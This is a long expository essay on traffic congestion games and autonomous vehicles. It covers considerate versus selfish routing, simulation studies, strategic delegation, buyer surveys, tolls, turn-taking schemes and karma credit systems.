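Outside series-parallel networks, considerate cars can increase total travel time even when every car can use every route. Yi and Wei show this with a Braess network that has an additional direct road from start to finish. With one set of delays, total travel time falls overall as the share of considerate cars grows. When they make the direct road slower, total travel time rises as that share goes from zero to about 5%. The considerate cars use the direct road, which takes 18.3 units of time, compared with 13.9 for the other routes in use. Some of the remaining drivers then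 move to the zigzag route through the middle, which increases delay on the roads at either end of it.

Total travel time rises by less than 0.1%, by a calculation from their published delays. This is far below Brown's 50%, which is a limit for networks chosen to make the result as bad as possible. Neither figure is an estimate for a real city.

Yi and Wei also give conditions under which the outcome is certain. If no route carries more human drivers than before, considerate cars don't raise the total. If all routes take equally long when empty, and delays on every road grow with the same power of traffic, considerate cars change nothing, because they rank the routes the same way selfish drivers do.

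Controlling the considerate cars centrally doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yi and Wei prove that when delay curves are straight or get steeper, a controller that routes all of these cars together can reach only the outcomes they would reach by choosing separately. But their controller treats the human drivers' routes as fixed. A controller that anticipated how those drivers would respond could do better. In the three-road example, it would leave the considerate cars on the side road, where they do no harm.

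### Teaching cars to count the delay

A car in a real city can't calculate its marginal cost from a delay curve. In Csömör, cars trained with a reward based on everyone's average travel time made traffic 7% slower, probably because the average obscured each car's own effect. The Kraków researchers have since tried to isolate that effect. They simulate a day of traffic, then run the same day again without one of the cars while every other vehicle keeps its route and departure time. The change in the others' total travel time is that car's marginal cost.

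Subtracting the others' travel time in the rerun without the car doesn't change which route is best. That time is the same whichever route the car would have taken, so subtracting it lowers the count for every route equally. But it removes delay the car didn't cause, which should make learning easier.

In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) first tried this with 22 drivers and two routes, one of which was best both for each driver and for the group. Ten of the drivers switched to self-driving cars. With the selfish reward, average travel times after training were 62–66 seconds for the cars and 64–70 for the human drivers. When the reward included the cars' effect on all drivers, the averages fell to 57–60 seconds for the cars and 51–52 for the humans. The cars didn't have to sacrifice anything,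 because the new reward gave them a clearer signal towards a route that was already in their own interest.

In the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where individual and collective interests differ, the benefit was almost zero. With 10 self-driving cars among 111 vehicles, total travel time fell by 5 seconds out of about 27,500, well within the variation between runs. The ten cars together saved about 7 seconds, almost all of it on one long trip.

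### Ingolstadt and Provins

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* is a much larger test, with 1,035 simulated vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt and 523 in the French town of Provins. Each trip has four possible routes. Human drivers learn for 300 days before self-driving cars replace some of them. These cars train for 10,000 days, or more than 27 years of daily commuting, and are then tested for 100 days. Each car learns separately, from a reward that subtracts its own travel time and β times its marginal cost.

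The table shows how average travel times in Ingolstadt change when 40% of the vehicles drive themselves, compared with before the self-driving cars arrived. Positive numbers mean shorter trips. Where only some of the self-driving cars are considerate, the rest are selfish.

| Considerate cars (β = 0.1) | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
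| All self-driving cars | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| The most influential 40% | −1.25% | +3.78% | +0.76% |
| The most influential 10% | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% |
| A random 10% | −1.60% | +3.75% | +0.54% |

The gain for human drivers is the most convincing result. Their loss shrank by 0.6 percentage points when each self-driving car counted the delay it caused to others, and their results varied by only about 0.2 points between the three runs. They were still worse off than before the self-driving cars arrived.

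The paper also concludes that the self-driving cars themselves benefit, based on a difference of 0.05 points, but their results varied by about 0.7 points between runs. A safer reading is that giving a little weight to the delay they cause others did them no measurable harm. The improvement for all vehicles, 0.38 points, is about as large as the variation between runs.

Heavier weights made the overall result worse. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 improved the result for human drivers by another 0.1 points but lowered it by 1.3 for the self-driving cars and by 0.5 for traffic as a whole, which put the total slightly below what selfish cars had achieved. At 0.5, both the self-driving cars and traffic as a whole did worse again. The pattern was similar in Provins, where a weight of 0.1 helped, but a weight of 1 made the total worse even though it brought the two groups' travel times closer together.

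This is odd, because on Pigou's roads the total keeps falling until β reaches 1. Selfish drivers can't be filling the space that the self-driving cars leave, because the simulated people stop learning once those cars arrive and keep choosing routes with the same probabilities. The cars may have got stuck in one of the bad equilibria that Chen and colleagues describe. They may instead have learned badly, because a marginal cost that sums small changes across a thousand other trips is noisy, and a larger β gives that noise more weight. The results don't show which explanation is right.

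The favourable results are also of limited use to a city because the simulation keeps human drivers' behaviour fixed. It therefore leaves out the main theoretical danger of partial adoption, which is that selfish drivers respond.

Calculating marginal costs also takes a lot of computation. Ingolstadt has about 414 self-driving cars in this test, so 10,000 days of training take more than 4 million additional simulations. The researchers therefore tried having only the most influential cars count the delay they cause to others. They sampled 800,000 days with different combinations of routes and ranked the cars by how much total travel time varied with each car's choice. Having only the top 40% count this delay kept about two thirds of the human drivers' gain and needed about 2.5 million additional simulations, including the sampling.

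The burden was also uneven. When only the most influential 10% were considerate, their trips ended up 0.18% longer than before, while the selfish self-driving cars' trips were 4.21% shorter. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with consideration, since the most influential cars could have had less to gain in the first place. When the researchers picked the considerate 10% at random, the gap was much smaller, with trips 3.45% shorter for the considerate cars and 3.78% shorter for the selfish ones. But the random cars also did less for everyone else, so the cars whose consideration helps others most seem to lose the most time by it.

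## Would passengers choose considerate cars?

A considerate car lengthens its passenger's trip to save other people time, so a passenger with a choice might prefer a selfish car. Choosing a car is therefore a separate game, played before anyone drives. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* takes each principal's agent (here, each passenger's car) as given and doesn't focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of agent. Economists have long studied such responses as strategic delegation, which means choosing an agent partly for its effect on what other people do.

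### Why appoint an agent unlike yourself?

In 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that an extortionist can gain by employing a sadist. Someone who only wants money gains nothing by carrying out a threat once the victim has refused to pay, so the victim may not believe it. A sadist's threat is easier to believe because the sadist would enjoy carrying it out.

The British economist John Vickers applied this idea to business in a 1985 paper, republished online as *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (2009). In his example, a competitor considers entering a monopolist's market. Entry would be profitable only if the monopolist didn't fight back. Once the competitor has entered, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting. Managers who care only about profit would therefore accommodate it, and the competitor, expecting this, would enter. If the managers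 were known to enjoy a fight, the competitor would stay out and the owners would earn more.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when two rival owners both try this. Each owner tells a manager to maximise profit alone or a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Suppose a product costs $40 to make, and its price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the two firms sell. A manager who maximises 70% profit and 30% revenue treats the $40 cost as $28, and so produces more. Their formulas give these profits:

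| First manager maximises | Second manager maximises | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | $400 | $400 |
| The mixture | Profit | $448 | $256 |
| The mixture | The mixture | $288 | $288 |

An owner who cares only about profit earns more by giving the manager the mixture, whatever the other owner does, because the rival's manager expects the extra output and produces less. If the rival's manager didn't know about the contract, they wouldn't cut output and the owner wouldn't gain. When both owners use the mixture, both earn less than if neither did.

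The result reverses when firms sell different products and compete on price. Each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival will then raise its prices too and both firms will earn more. Choosing between congested roads is more like competing on quantity, since a car that is committed to a road makes that road less attractive to others.

The two-car game has a mild case of strategic delegation. With the passengers' original payoffs, the second passenger is safer keeping the original car than getting one with exactly their preferences, because the original car always takes the autobahn, which rules out AB.

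### Two cars for sale

Suppose instead that both passengers value trips as the cars score them: 6 for the autobahn alone, 3 for sharing it, 2 for the beachfront alone and 0 for sharing it. Each passenger buys either a considerate car or a stubborn one. If both cars are considerate, a fair coin toss decides which one takes the autobahn. A stubborn car always takes the autobahn, and a considerate car paired with a stubborn one takes the beachfront.

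| First passenger buys | Second passenger buys | First passenger gets | Second passenger gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | Considerate | 4 | 4 |
| Stubborn | Considerate | 6 | 2 |
| Considerate | Stubborn | 2 | 6 |
| Stubborn | Stubborn | 3 | 3 |

The stubborn car is the dominant choice. Its buyer gets a payoff of 6 instead of 4 if the other passenger buys a considerate car, and 3 instead of 2 if the other passenger buys a stubborn one. Both passengers therefore buy stubborn cars and get 3 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had bought considerate cars.

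Choosing which car to buy is a prisoner's dilemma, even though choosing a route was not. The coin toss keeps two considerate cars from both taking the beachfront, so the passengers now have a cooperative outcome that both prefer to the jam.

The stubborn car behaves just like the selfish car in the original example, whose dominant choice was the autobahn. Schelling's extortionist had to find someone crueller than himself, but this passenger only needs a car that shares their preferences, unlike the considerate car, which departs from them.

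One considerate car is also enough to prevent the jam. A stubborn car and a considerate one get 8 points between them, the same as two considerate cars. A passenger who buys the only stubborn car takes 2 points from the other passenger, and the average falls only when both buy stubborn cars.

### What the dilemma depends on

A considerate car has to recognise a stubborn one in order to give way to it. If it can't, and chooses its road by coin toss, it will meet the stubborn car on the autobahn half the time. Its passenger then averages 2.5 points and the stubborn car's passenger 4.5. Buying a stubborn car is still dominant, but against a considerate car it gains only half a point. It gains 2 points if the considerate car always gives way, which makes stubborn cars more attractive to buy.

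A better design might share the autobahn with considerate cars and refuse to yield to stubborn ones. Against this design, the buyer of a stubborn car would get 3, while another buyer of the same design would get 4. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes earlier work on a similar distinction between "Samaritan" agents, which always cooperate, and "Discriminatory" agents, which cooperate only with cooperative partners. The two types of agent can affect the spread of cooperation differently.

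The purchase game also assumes that the cars meet only once. Suppose a considerate car gives way to a stubborn one on the first trip and takes the autobahn on every later trip. After four trips, the stubborn car's passenger has 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15 points, one fewer than a passenger gets from four trips when both cars are considerate. This strategy could work for neighbours who commute at the same time every day, but most pairs of cars in a city don't meet repeatedly.

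The outcome also depends on who supplies the cars. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) imagines two cars of the same make passing each other, each able to drive aggressively or defensively. Aggression is the dominant strategy, but both would do better if both drove defensively. Because the cars run the same algorithm, they will both do the same thing, and Conitzer notes that the algorithm's designer can commit them both. A company that supplied both cars in the purchase game would choose between 4 points for each customer and 3. Two competing companies would each be tempted to advertise the stubborn model. The game doesn't include any rule or payment that could remove this temptation.

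### A thousand buyers

Fershtman and Judd found that owners stop distorting their managers' aims as the number of firms grows, because no single firm can influence the rest. Similarly, one car among a thousand won't make others avoid a road by sticking to it, but its buyer still gets a quicker trip.

The table shows this for Pigou's roads, where the considerate cars give full weight to the delay they cause others. When there are more than 500 considerate cars, they draw lots for the places on the narrow road.

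| Considerate cars out of 1,000 | Trip in a selfish car, minutes | Average trip in a considerate car | Average trip for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first people to buy considerate cars lose almost no time by taking the wide road, since the narrow road is nearly as slow. As more people buy them, the narrow road gets faster for everyone else, which makes selfish cars more attractive. Traffic reaches the system optimum if half the cars are considerate, but passengers who care only about their own trip would prefer to be in the selfish half.

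Considerate cars are easier to sell if they give less weight to others' delay. If every car gives it a quarter of full weight, the average trip takes 0.84 minutes and a trip on the narrow road takes 0.8 minutes. A passenger who switched to a selfish car would save about 2 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds if the other cars gave others' delay full weight.

### What people choose in advance

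All of this assumes people buy whichever car gets them there fastest. In some experiments, people who set a machine's behaviour in advance were more generous than those who acted in the moment.

The best-known experiments are by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*. In the first of five, 96 Americans recruited online played in groups of four. At each of ten stops in a simulated car, they could turn on the air conditioning for their comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half of them decided on the spot, and the other half programmed the car beforehand. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, those who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

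The five experiments had 1,225 participants in all. According to Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the second suggested that the effect arose because programming made the immediate reward less prominent in people's minds. The effect persisted when people could reprogram their cars during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. People adjusted their programs to how others behaved, so their generosity was conditional.

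Planning ahead may matter more to fairness than using a machine. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) also found that people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent. But *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), which reviews de Melo's work on fairness, reports the same result when participants simply listed in advance what they would do in each situation.

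In their own experiment, people played in groups of six, each starting with 40 units of money. Over ten rounds, the group had to pay 120 units into a common account or face a 90% risk of losing whatever its members had kept. Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target, as did 13 of the 15 whose members each picked a ready-made agent and 7 of the 8 whose members customised one. With so few groups, these differences could easily be due to chance.

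A larger experiment had less encouraging results. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, tested 460 people in groups of four. As before, people who programmed an agent contributed in more rounds. But when players could choose among five amounts in each round, 91% of the groups whose members played the game themselves succeeded, and groups with agents did significantly worse. The agents' contributions were less precise, and their groups shared the burden less equally.

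Generous cars would still have to coordinate their routes, and someone would still end up on the slower one. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that high inequality may discourage people from delegating to AI even where it would be most useful.

De Melo's air-conditioning game avoided this difficulty, since all four players could cooperate at once by making the same choice. It also gave nobody a strategic reason to program a selfish car. Players chose simultaneously and without communicating, so nobody could commit to a stubborn car and show it to the others to make them give way. The experiments therefore offer some evidence of how generous people are when they plan ahead, but they don't test the purchase game.

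How people give instructions could also change the result. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* reports a 2025 finding by Köbis and colleagues that people asked machines for more dishonest behaviour when they could set a broad goal or supply training examples instead of spelling out each action. "Fastest route" is that kind of broad goal, and a passenger can choose it from a menu without deciding to delay anyone.

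AI assistance during a drive may also make people less considerate. In *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, Shirado (2025) studied 120 pairs of people who steered either real robotic vehicles by remote control or virtual ones. The study found that realism encouraged people to return favours, but AI assistance made them more self-centred.

### A car for other people to buy

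In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016; reprinted with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people directly about buying cars that put others first. Their six online surveys of 1,928 Americans were about crashes in which a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or some pedestrians.

In one survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the self-sacrificing program a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy. When people imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a self-sacrificing car and 50 for one that protected its passengers.

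Requiring everyone to buy the same kind of car would remove the temptation, but respondents disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the government did not regulate its crash programming and 21 if the government required self-sacrifice. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the adoption of safer cars. They also caution that opinion could change, since they measured it at the very start of a public debate.

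People approve of such a car for others but not for themselves, as in the purchase game, where each passenger would like the other to have the considerate car. But the numbers shouldn't carry over to traffic. Someone who refuses to die for ten strangers might not mind arriving a minute late for them, and a lower fare can make up for the delay. However, a considerate car could take a slower road every morning, whereas most passengers will never be in such a crash.

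The size of the benefit to others also affects what people accept. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. A car that gives full weight to others' delay would delay its passenger by a minute to save strangers a total of 61 seconds, which many passengers might find unreasonable. Giving way in the two-car game is easier to defend, because it loses the passenger one point and saves the other car three.

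Later research suggests that people's moral judgments are less self-protective than their stated buying plans. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier study in which people judged whether a car should sacrifice its passenger or a pedestrian, taking the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Taking the passenger's viewpoint made people more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most still favoured sacrificing the passenger. However, people give up nothing when they judge what a car should do or tell a survey what they would buy.

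### Who follows advice that helps everyone else?

Advice to take a longer route for the common good is a closer test, because it involves congestion and a small personal inconvenience. *Designing mobile application messages to impact route choice* surveyed football fans, students and university staff about walking through a crowded Munich station. About half would have taken the shortest route without advice, but that share fell to as little as a quarter when an app message suggested a detour, depending on the wording. People were more willing to follow the advice when the message included live information about the crowding.

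These were stated choices about a short walk, but even partial compliance can be valuable. On Pigou's roads, if a quarter of the drivers agreed to take the wide road and the rest stayed on the narrow one, they would achieve three quarters of the possible reduction in travel time. *Guiding crowds when facing limited compliance*, which studies the same station, criticises the common assumption in guidance strategies that everyone will obey.

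People may comply less once they see others complying. *The Role of Incomplete Information and Others' Choice in Reducing Traffic* (Romano, Mosso and Merlone, 2016) reports a pilot experiment on a Braess network in which participants became more competitive when the other players cooperated, and traffic got worse. The purchase game has the same incentive, since a stubborn car gains its buyer 2 points against a considerate car but only 1 against another stubborn one.

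Human drivers may also take advantage of considerate cars they can recognise. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. A driver who has learned that a certain make of car always gives way has little reason to give way in return.

Advice to take considerate routes sometimes brings little benefit. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a modelling study of Rio de Janeiro around the 2016 Olympics. During the Games, drivers who kept to their usual routes would have had trips up to 7% longer than if they had taken either their own quickest routes or the routes that were best for everyone. Most of that gain came from abandoning the usual routes, which a car can do by choosing the quickest route for its own passenger.

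### When a disloyal car goes unsold

Conitzer argues that a car's owner may expect it to put her safety ahead of other people's and to keep her location private. If cars don't meet these expectations, fewer people may buy them, and society could lose more than it gained from the cars' better behaviour. He cites the crash surveys as an example.

Losing even a small share of buyers could cancel the benefit of making self-driving cars considerate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each self-driving car brings society $1,000 a year in avoided crashes, and that making it considerate adds $100 in time saved. If more than about 9% of buyers then decided not to buy one, the total benefit would be lower than with selfish cars.

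This depends on self-driving cars doing a lot of good. They may if they prevent many crashes, but the case that they reduce congestion is weaker. Selfish self-driving cars lengthened human drivers' trips in several of the Kraków group's simulations, and driverless taxis drive many of their miles without passengers. If a selfish car would make traffic worse, other people on the road lose nothing when nobody buys it.

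Passengers also can't object to a car's consideration for other travelers unless they know about it. In the Ingolstadt simulation, giving a small weight to others' delay made no measurable difference to the self-driving cars' average trip. A passenger could hardly detect that weight during a ride, and robotaxi riders don't know how the company weighs their time. They could still resent finding out later that the car had been slowing them down for strangers.

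A carmaker can offer its passengers partial loyalty. Conitzer notes that a car could be selfish in its decisions while sharing all its data, or altruistic while keeping data private. By the same reasoning, a company could promise to protect its passengers first in a crash and still have its cars consider a little of the delay they cause others when choosing routes. The promise would address the fear reflected in the crash surveys, and the routing would add only a few seconds to passengers' trips.

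## What could get the cars onto different roads?

Even if many buyers never choose considerate cars, an authority, a taxi company or the cars themselves could get selfish cars to spread out by changing the conditions under which the cars choose roads. The results for the two-car game are again calculated from its payoffs.

### A charge for the autobahn

Suppose an authority charges t points for using the autobahn. If the other car is on the autobahn, the autobahn is worth 3 − t and the beachfront 2, so a charge above 1 makes the beachfront better. If the other car is on the beachfront, the autobahn is worth 6 − t and the beachfront 0, so the autobahn is better for any charge below 6. With a charge between 1 and 6, each car therefore does better on the road the other isn't using. The jam is no longer an equilibrium, but AB and BA both are.

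But the charge doesn't settle which car pays it. If the cars can't communicate, each may choose at random. They are in equilibrium when each takes the autobahn with the probability p that makes both roads equally good for the other:

3p + 6(1 − p) − t = 2p, so p = (6 − t)/5.

With a charge of 3, p is 0.6. The cars then split up on 48% of trips, meet on the autobahn on 36% and meet on the beachfront on 16%. Their welfare before tolls is 0.48 · 4 + 0.36 · 3 = 3, the same as in the jam. After tolls, it is only 1.2 per car. Welfare before tolls is highest with a charge of 2, when p is 0.8 and welfare is 3.2. If the charge is above 3, the cars meet on the beachfront so often that welfare before tolls is lower than in the jam.

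### Charging for the delay itself

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay they cause to everyone else. When 500 drivers use Pigou's narrow road, each one delays the others by half a minute in total. A toll worth half a minute cancels the narrow road's advantage over the wide one, so the drivers choose to split evenly. At $21 an hour, the median value of time that Small, Winston and Yan estimated for Californian commuters, the toll is 17.5 cents.

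The drivers gain nothing from this alone. Each still bears the equivalent of a one-minute trip, in time alone or in time and money. The whole gain is the $87.50 the authority collects, which equals the value of the 250 driver-minutes saved. Who benefits depends on how the authority spends it.

When traffic is a continuous stream, these tolls make every equilibrium optimal. When traffic is modeled as individual cars, *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that the tolls make the best equilibrium optimal, but the worst equilibrium can be worse than it would be without tolls. A car that pays for the delay it causes makes the same choices as a car whose objective includes that delay, so either can get stuck on a bad route. The danger should be smaller in a real city, because *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a proof that all the equilibria come close to the optimum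 when there are many cars. The two results are compatible because that proof keeps the road network fixed as the number of cars grows, while the 2019 result uses the worst network for each number of cars.

In the two-car game, this kind of toll charges each car 3 points if they share the autobahn, 2 points if they share the beachfront, and nothing if they take different roads. If the cars choose at random, each now takes the autobahn 80% of the time, so their welfare is 3.2, and nobody has to search for the best flat charge.

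### When a minute is worth more to some people

Suppose half of Pigou's drivers value a minute at 20 cents and the other half at 50 cents. With 500 cars on the narrow road, each saves half a minute, worth 10 cents to a driver in the first group and 25 cents to one in the second. Any toll between those amounts splits the traffic evenly and gives the faster road to the drivers who value it more, without anyone having to state what their time is worth.

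Tolls are harder to set on larger networks, because the marginal-cost formula gives a delay in minutes and drivers put different money values on a minute. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) calls it unrealistic to charge each person a different price for the same road, and uses linear programming to test whether tolls that are the same for everyone can produce a desired traffic pattern. According to *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, the main proofs that such tolls can produce the system optimum date from 2003 and 2004, first for a single origin and destination and then for any network.

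Those proofs concern steady traffic. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) studies traffic that changes over time and shows that a toll may have to jump. Suppose one route is always two minutes quicker than another. Until eight o'clock, the drivers who divide themselves between the two routes value a minute at 20 cents. After eight, a different group divides itself between them and values a minute at 50 cents. The toll on the quicker route has to make the two routes equally attractive to whichever group is using both, so at eight it must jump from 40 cents to $1. If both groups used both routes at once, no toll would work.

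Passengers may also care about things other than travel time. In *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026) let travellers value several possible outcomes differently. Their routing examples use destinations as outcomes, but their definition would also allow "arriving by the beachfront" as a separate outcome. They prove that marginal-cost prices, with an extra charge on roads that have reached capacity, can make the best result an equilibrium. This requires that a traveller's utility is the value of the outcome minus the cost of congestion, and that total delay on each road grows at a steady or rising rate. It also requires travellers to choose according to their own valuations, which the first passenger's car doesn't do.

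Willingness to pay is an imperfect guide to need, because a driver who won't pay 25 cents to save half a minute may be poor rather than patient. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) warns that tolls can burden less affluent drivers disproportionately, and Brown and Das note that democratic societies have repeatedly rejected marginal-cost pricing because drivers saw it as unfair or unnecessary. Most existing schemes are also much cruder than the theory. According to *CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022), they charge flat rates for a zone, a boundary or a single facility at certain hours, partly because ideal tolls are hard to calculate and apply in real time.

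### A menu of routes

A taxi company could let passengers choose among routes at different prices. Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, model such a service on parallel roads. Human drivers take the quickest road. Passengers of the self-driving service see the time and price of each route, and can also decline the ride and walk or take public transport. Each route has a score for each passenger:

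score = −(weight on time × minutes) − (weight on money × price).

The weights vary between people. The probability that someone picks an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so people usually, but not always, choose what suits them best.

A planner then looks for prices that keep the average trip short and the number of travellers high. If only the average trip counted, the planner would set prices so high that nobody used the service. The company must also make a minimum profit after fuel costs, and every passenger must see the same menu.

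In this model, cars travel at full speed until the road reaches a critical density. Beyond that, adding cars reduces the number that get through, so moving a few passengers to another road can prevent clogging. Bıyık and colleagues conclude from simulations and user studies that carefully designed prices can significantly increase the traffic the roads carry.

The planner needs to know how passengers weigh time against money. *The Green Choice* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, avoids guessing this from age, income or job because people may not share such details accurately, and people with similar details still choose differently. Few could put a number on the trade-off themselves. The software instead shows people sample menus and learns from their choices. One choice among four options gives at most two bits of information, so the software picks the menus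 whose answers should be most informative.

The planner in this model is benevolent, but a real company might use the same knowledge to find out how much each passenger would pay to escape a jam.

The model also assumes that nobody would choose a slower route unless it were cheaper, yet the first passenger would gladly take the slower beachfront route at the same fare. A real menu would still let this passenger choose it, but the planner's forecast would be wrong until the model included a weight for scenery.

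### Taking turns

A shared coin toss and a charge for using the autobahn work much better together than either does alone. The toss gives each car an average of 4, but only if the loser stays off the autobahn. With a charge of 2 points, the loser gets 2 on the beachfront and only 1 if it joins the other car on the autobahn, so it stays on the beachfront. The toss also decides which car pays, which the charge alone could not do.

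Cars that meet repeatedly can alternate instead, and may not need a charge. Suppose a car values the next trip at δ times the present one, the trip after that at δ² times, and so on. The car that should give way today gets 2 now, 6 next time, then 2 again. If it takes the autobahn out of turn, the other car responds by never giving way again, and both score 3 on every trip. Giving way is at least as good if

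(2 + 6δ)/(1 − δ²) ≥ 3/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ² gives 2 + 6δ ≥ 3 + 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. Compared with the jam, a car that gives way loses one point today and gains three on the next trip. The threat of sharing the autobahn is believable because both cars would do that on a single trip anyway.

A third is a low threshold, but δ also has to reflect the chance of meeting again. Two cars with a one-in-ten chance of another encounter have no reason to alternate. The same is true if it is known in advance which trip will be their last. Neither car would give way on that trip, so neither would have a reason to give way on the one before, and so on back to the first.

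Helbing and colleagues tested whether people would start taking turns on their own. The payoffs were almost equivalent to those of the two cars. Multiplying the cars' scores by 100 and subtracting 300 gives the points in the experiment, except that two people who met on the side road lost 200 points instead of 300. Each pair played at least 300 rounds. Most pairs began by sharing the freeway, and 17 of the 24 eventually settled into taking turns.

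One player had to take the side road first, at a loss, and the other had to take it next. Many early exchanges broke down when one player took the freeway twice in a row. The partner could punish this by going back to the freeway too. The seven pairs that never settled often included someone who rarely changed route, so they seldom came across the pattern of taking turns. For two players who switch routes with frequencies r₁ and r₂, the expected wait for a first matching exchange is 2/(r₁r₂) rounds. If both switch in a fifth of rounds, that is 50 rounds. The corresponding formula for four players gives about 1,670.

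People who had already learned to alternate in pairs did so quickly in groups of four. A programmer could give cars that experience before their first trip.

### Rotating a whole city

Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) extend turn-taking to road networks in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*. A central system keeps traffic at the system optimum every day but changes who drives which route. In one of their examples, 18 drivers share three routes. Four drivers take 15 minutes, six take 14 and eight take 9, an average of 12. If the 18 places are put in a list and everyone moves one place along it each day, each driver averages 12 minutes over 18 days. Moving two places a day cuts the cycle to nine days.

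In a model of Barcelona, the median cycle lasted 11 days, but one in twenty lasted more than 90 and the longest lasted 777. A simpler rule, which gives the next day's fastest routes to the people with the worst record so far, removed 93% of the initial inequality within ten days but did not always eliminate it. Hoffmann and colleagues report a 3% saving in travel time, or 670 hours a day, but the totals in their comparison of five cities imply about 2.3%, or 490 hours.

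Rotation can't help everyone. For 17.5% of origin-destination pairs in Barcelona, the average trip is longer under the system optimum than in the user equilibrium, so even if people making the same trip take equal turns on the slower routes, all of them end up worse off.

Drivers may also be tempted to cheat. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the assigned route for a day can benefit a driver, and mention expulsion as a possible penalty, but expulsion may not be a penalty at all. If Pigou's 1,000 drivers alternate between the roads, their trips average 0.75 minutes. A driver expelled from the scheme could take the narrow road every day and arrive in half a minute, as long as the others carried on alternating. In the two-car game, one car can punish the other by bringing back the jam, but a thousand drivers won't ruin their own trips to punish one. The scheme needs a way to keep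 cheats off the narrow road, or a fleet whose cars follow instructions.

### Credits that money can't buy

A strict rota may send you along the slow road on the morning of a job interview. Credit schemes let people choose which days they take the slow road. *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies* (Salazar, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a currency called karma for choosing between two routes. Travellers spend karma to take the fast road and earn it by taking the slow one, and they can't buy or trade it.

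The price is set so that the total paid equals the total earned when traffic is at the system optimum. On Pigou's original roads, half the drivers take each road, so a fast trip costs as much as a slow trip earns. With the steeper narrow road, 669 drivers take the fast road and 331 take the slow one, so a slow trip pays for about two fast ones. A traveller with a moderate balance takes the fast road on days when their urgency is above average and the slow road on other days. The planner doesn't need to know how urgency varies across the population. In simulations, the scheme reached the system optimum with 14–20% less perceived discomfort than under a central planner who ignored urgency.

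*CARMA* uses bids instead of fixed prices. Each morning, commuters bid karma for a fast lane that admits only as many cars as it can carry without congestion, and the rest use a slow lane. The system redistributes the collected karma at the end of the day. In numerical tests, this cut congestion almost as much as an optimal toll, and income gave nobody an advantage. Elokda and colleagues concede that bidding would be less intuitive for commuters than existing policies and harder for cities to introduce.

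Karma gives people a reason to be honest about urgency, which is hard to do without money. If a planner only asked, everyone could say they were in a hurry every day. A passenger who exaggerates today has less karma to spend on a day that matters more.

People seem able to use a karma system. For *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues recruited 400 people online, who played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. In each round, the software matched people in random pairs and told each of them privately how much winning would be worth. About 90% did better than they would have under random allocation, which stood in for turn-taking and other schemes that ignore urgency. Most of the rest had stopped taking part. The gains were smaller than in theory, mainly because people bid too much when little was at stake. The prize was abstract, so we can learn little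 from the experiment about how commuters would feel about losing. American food banks have used a similar system to share out donations.

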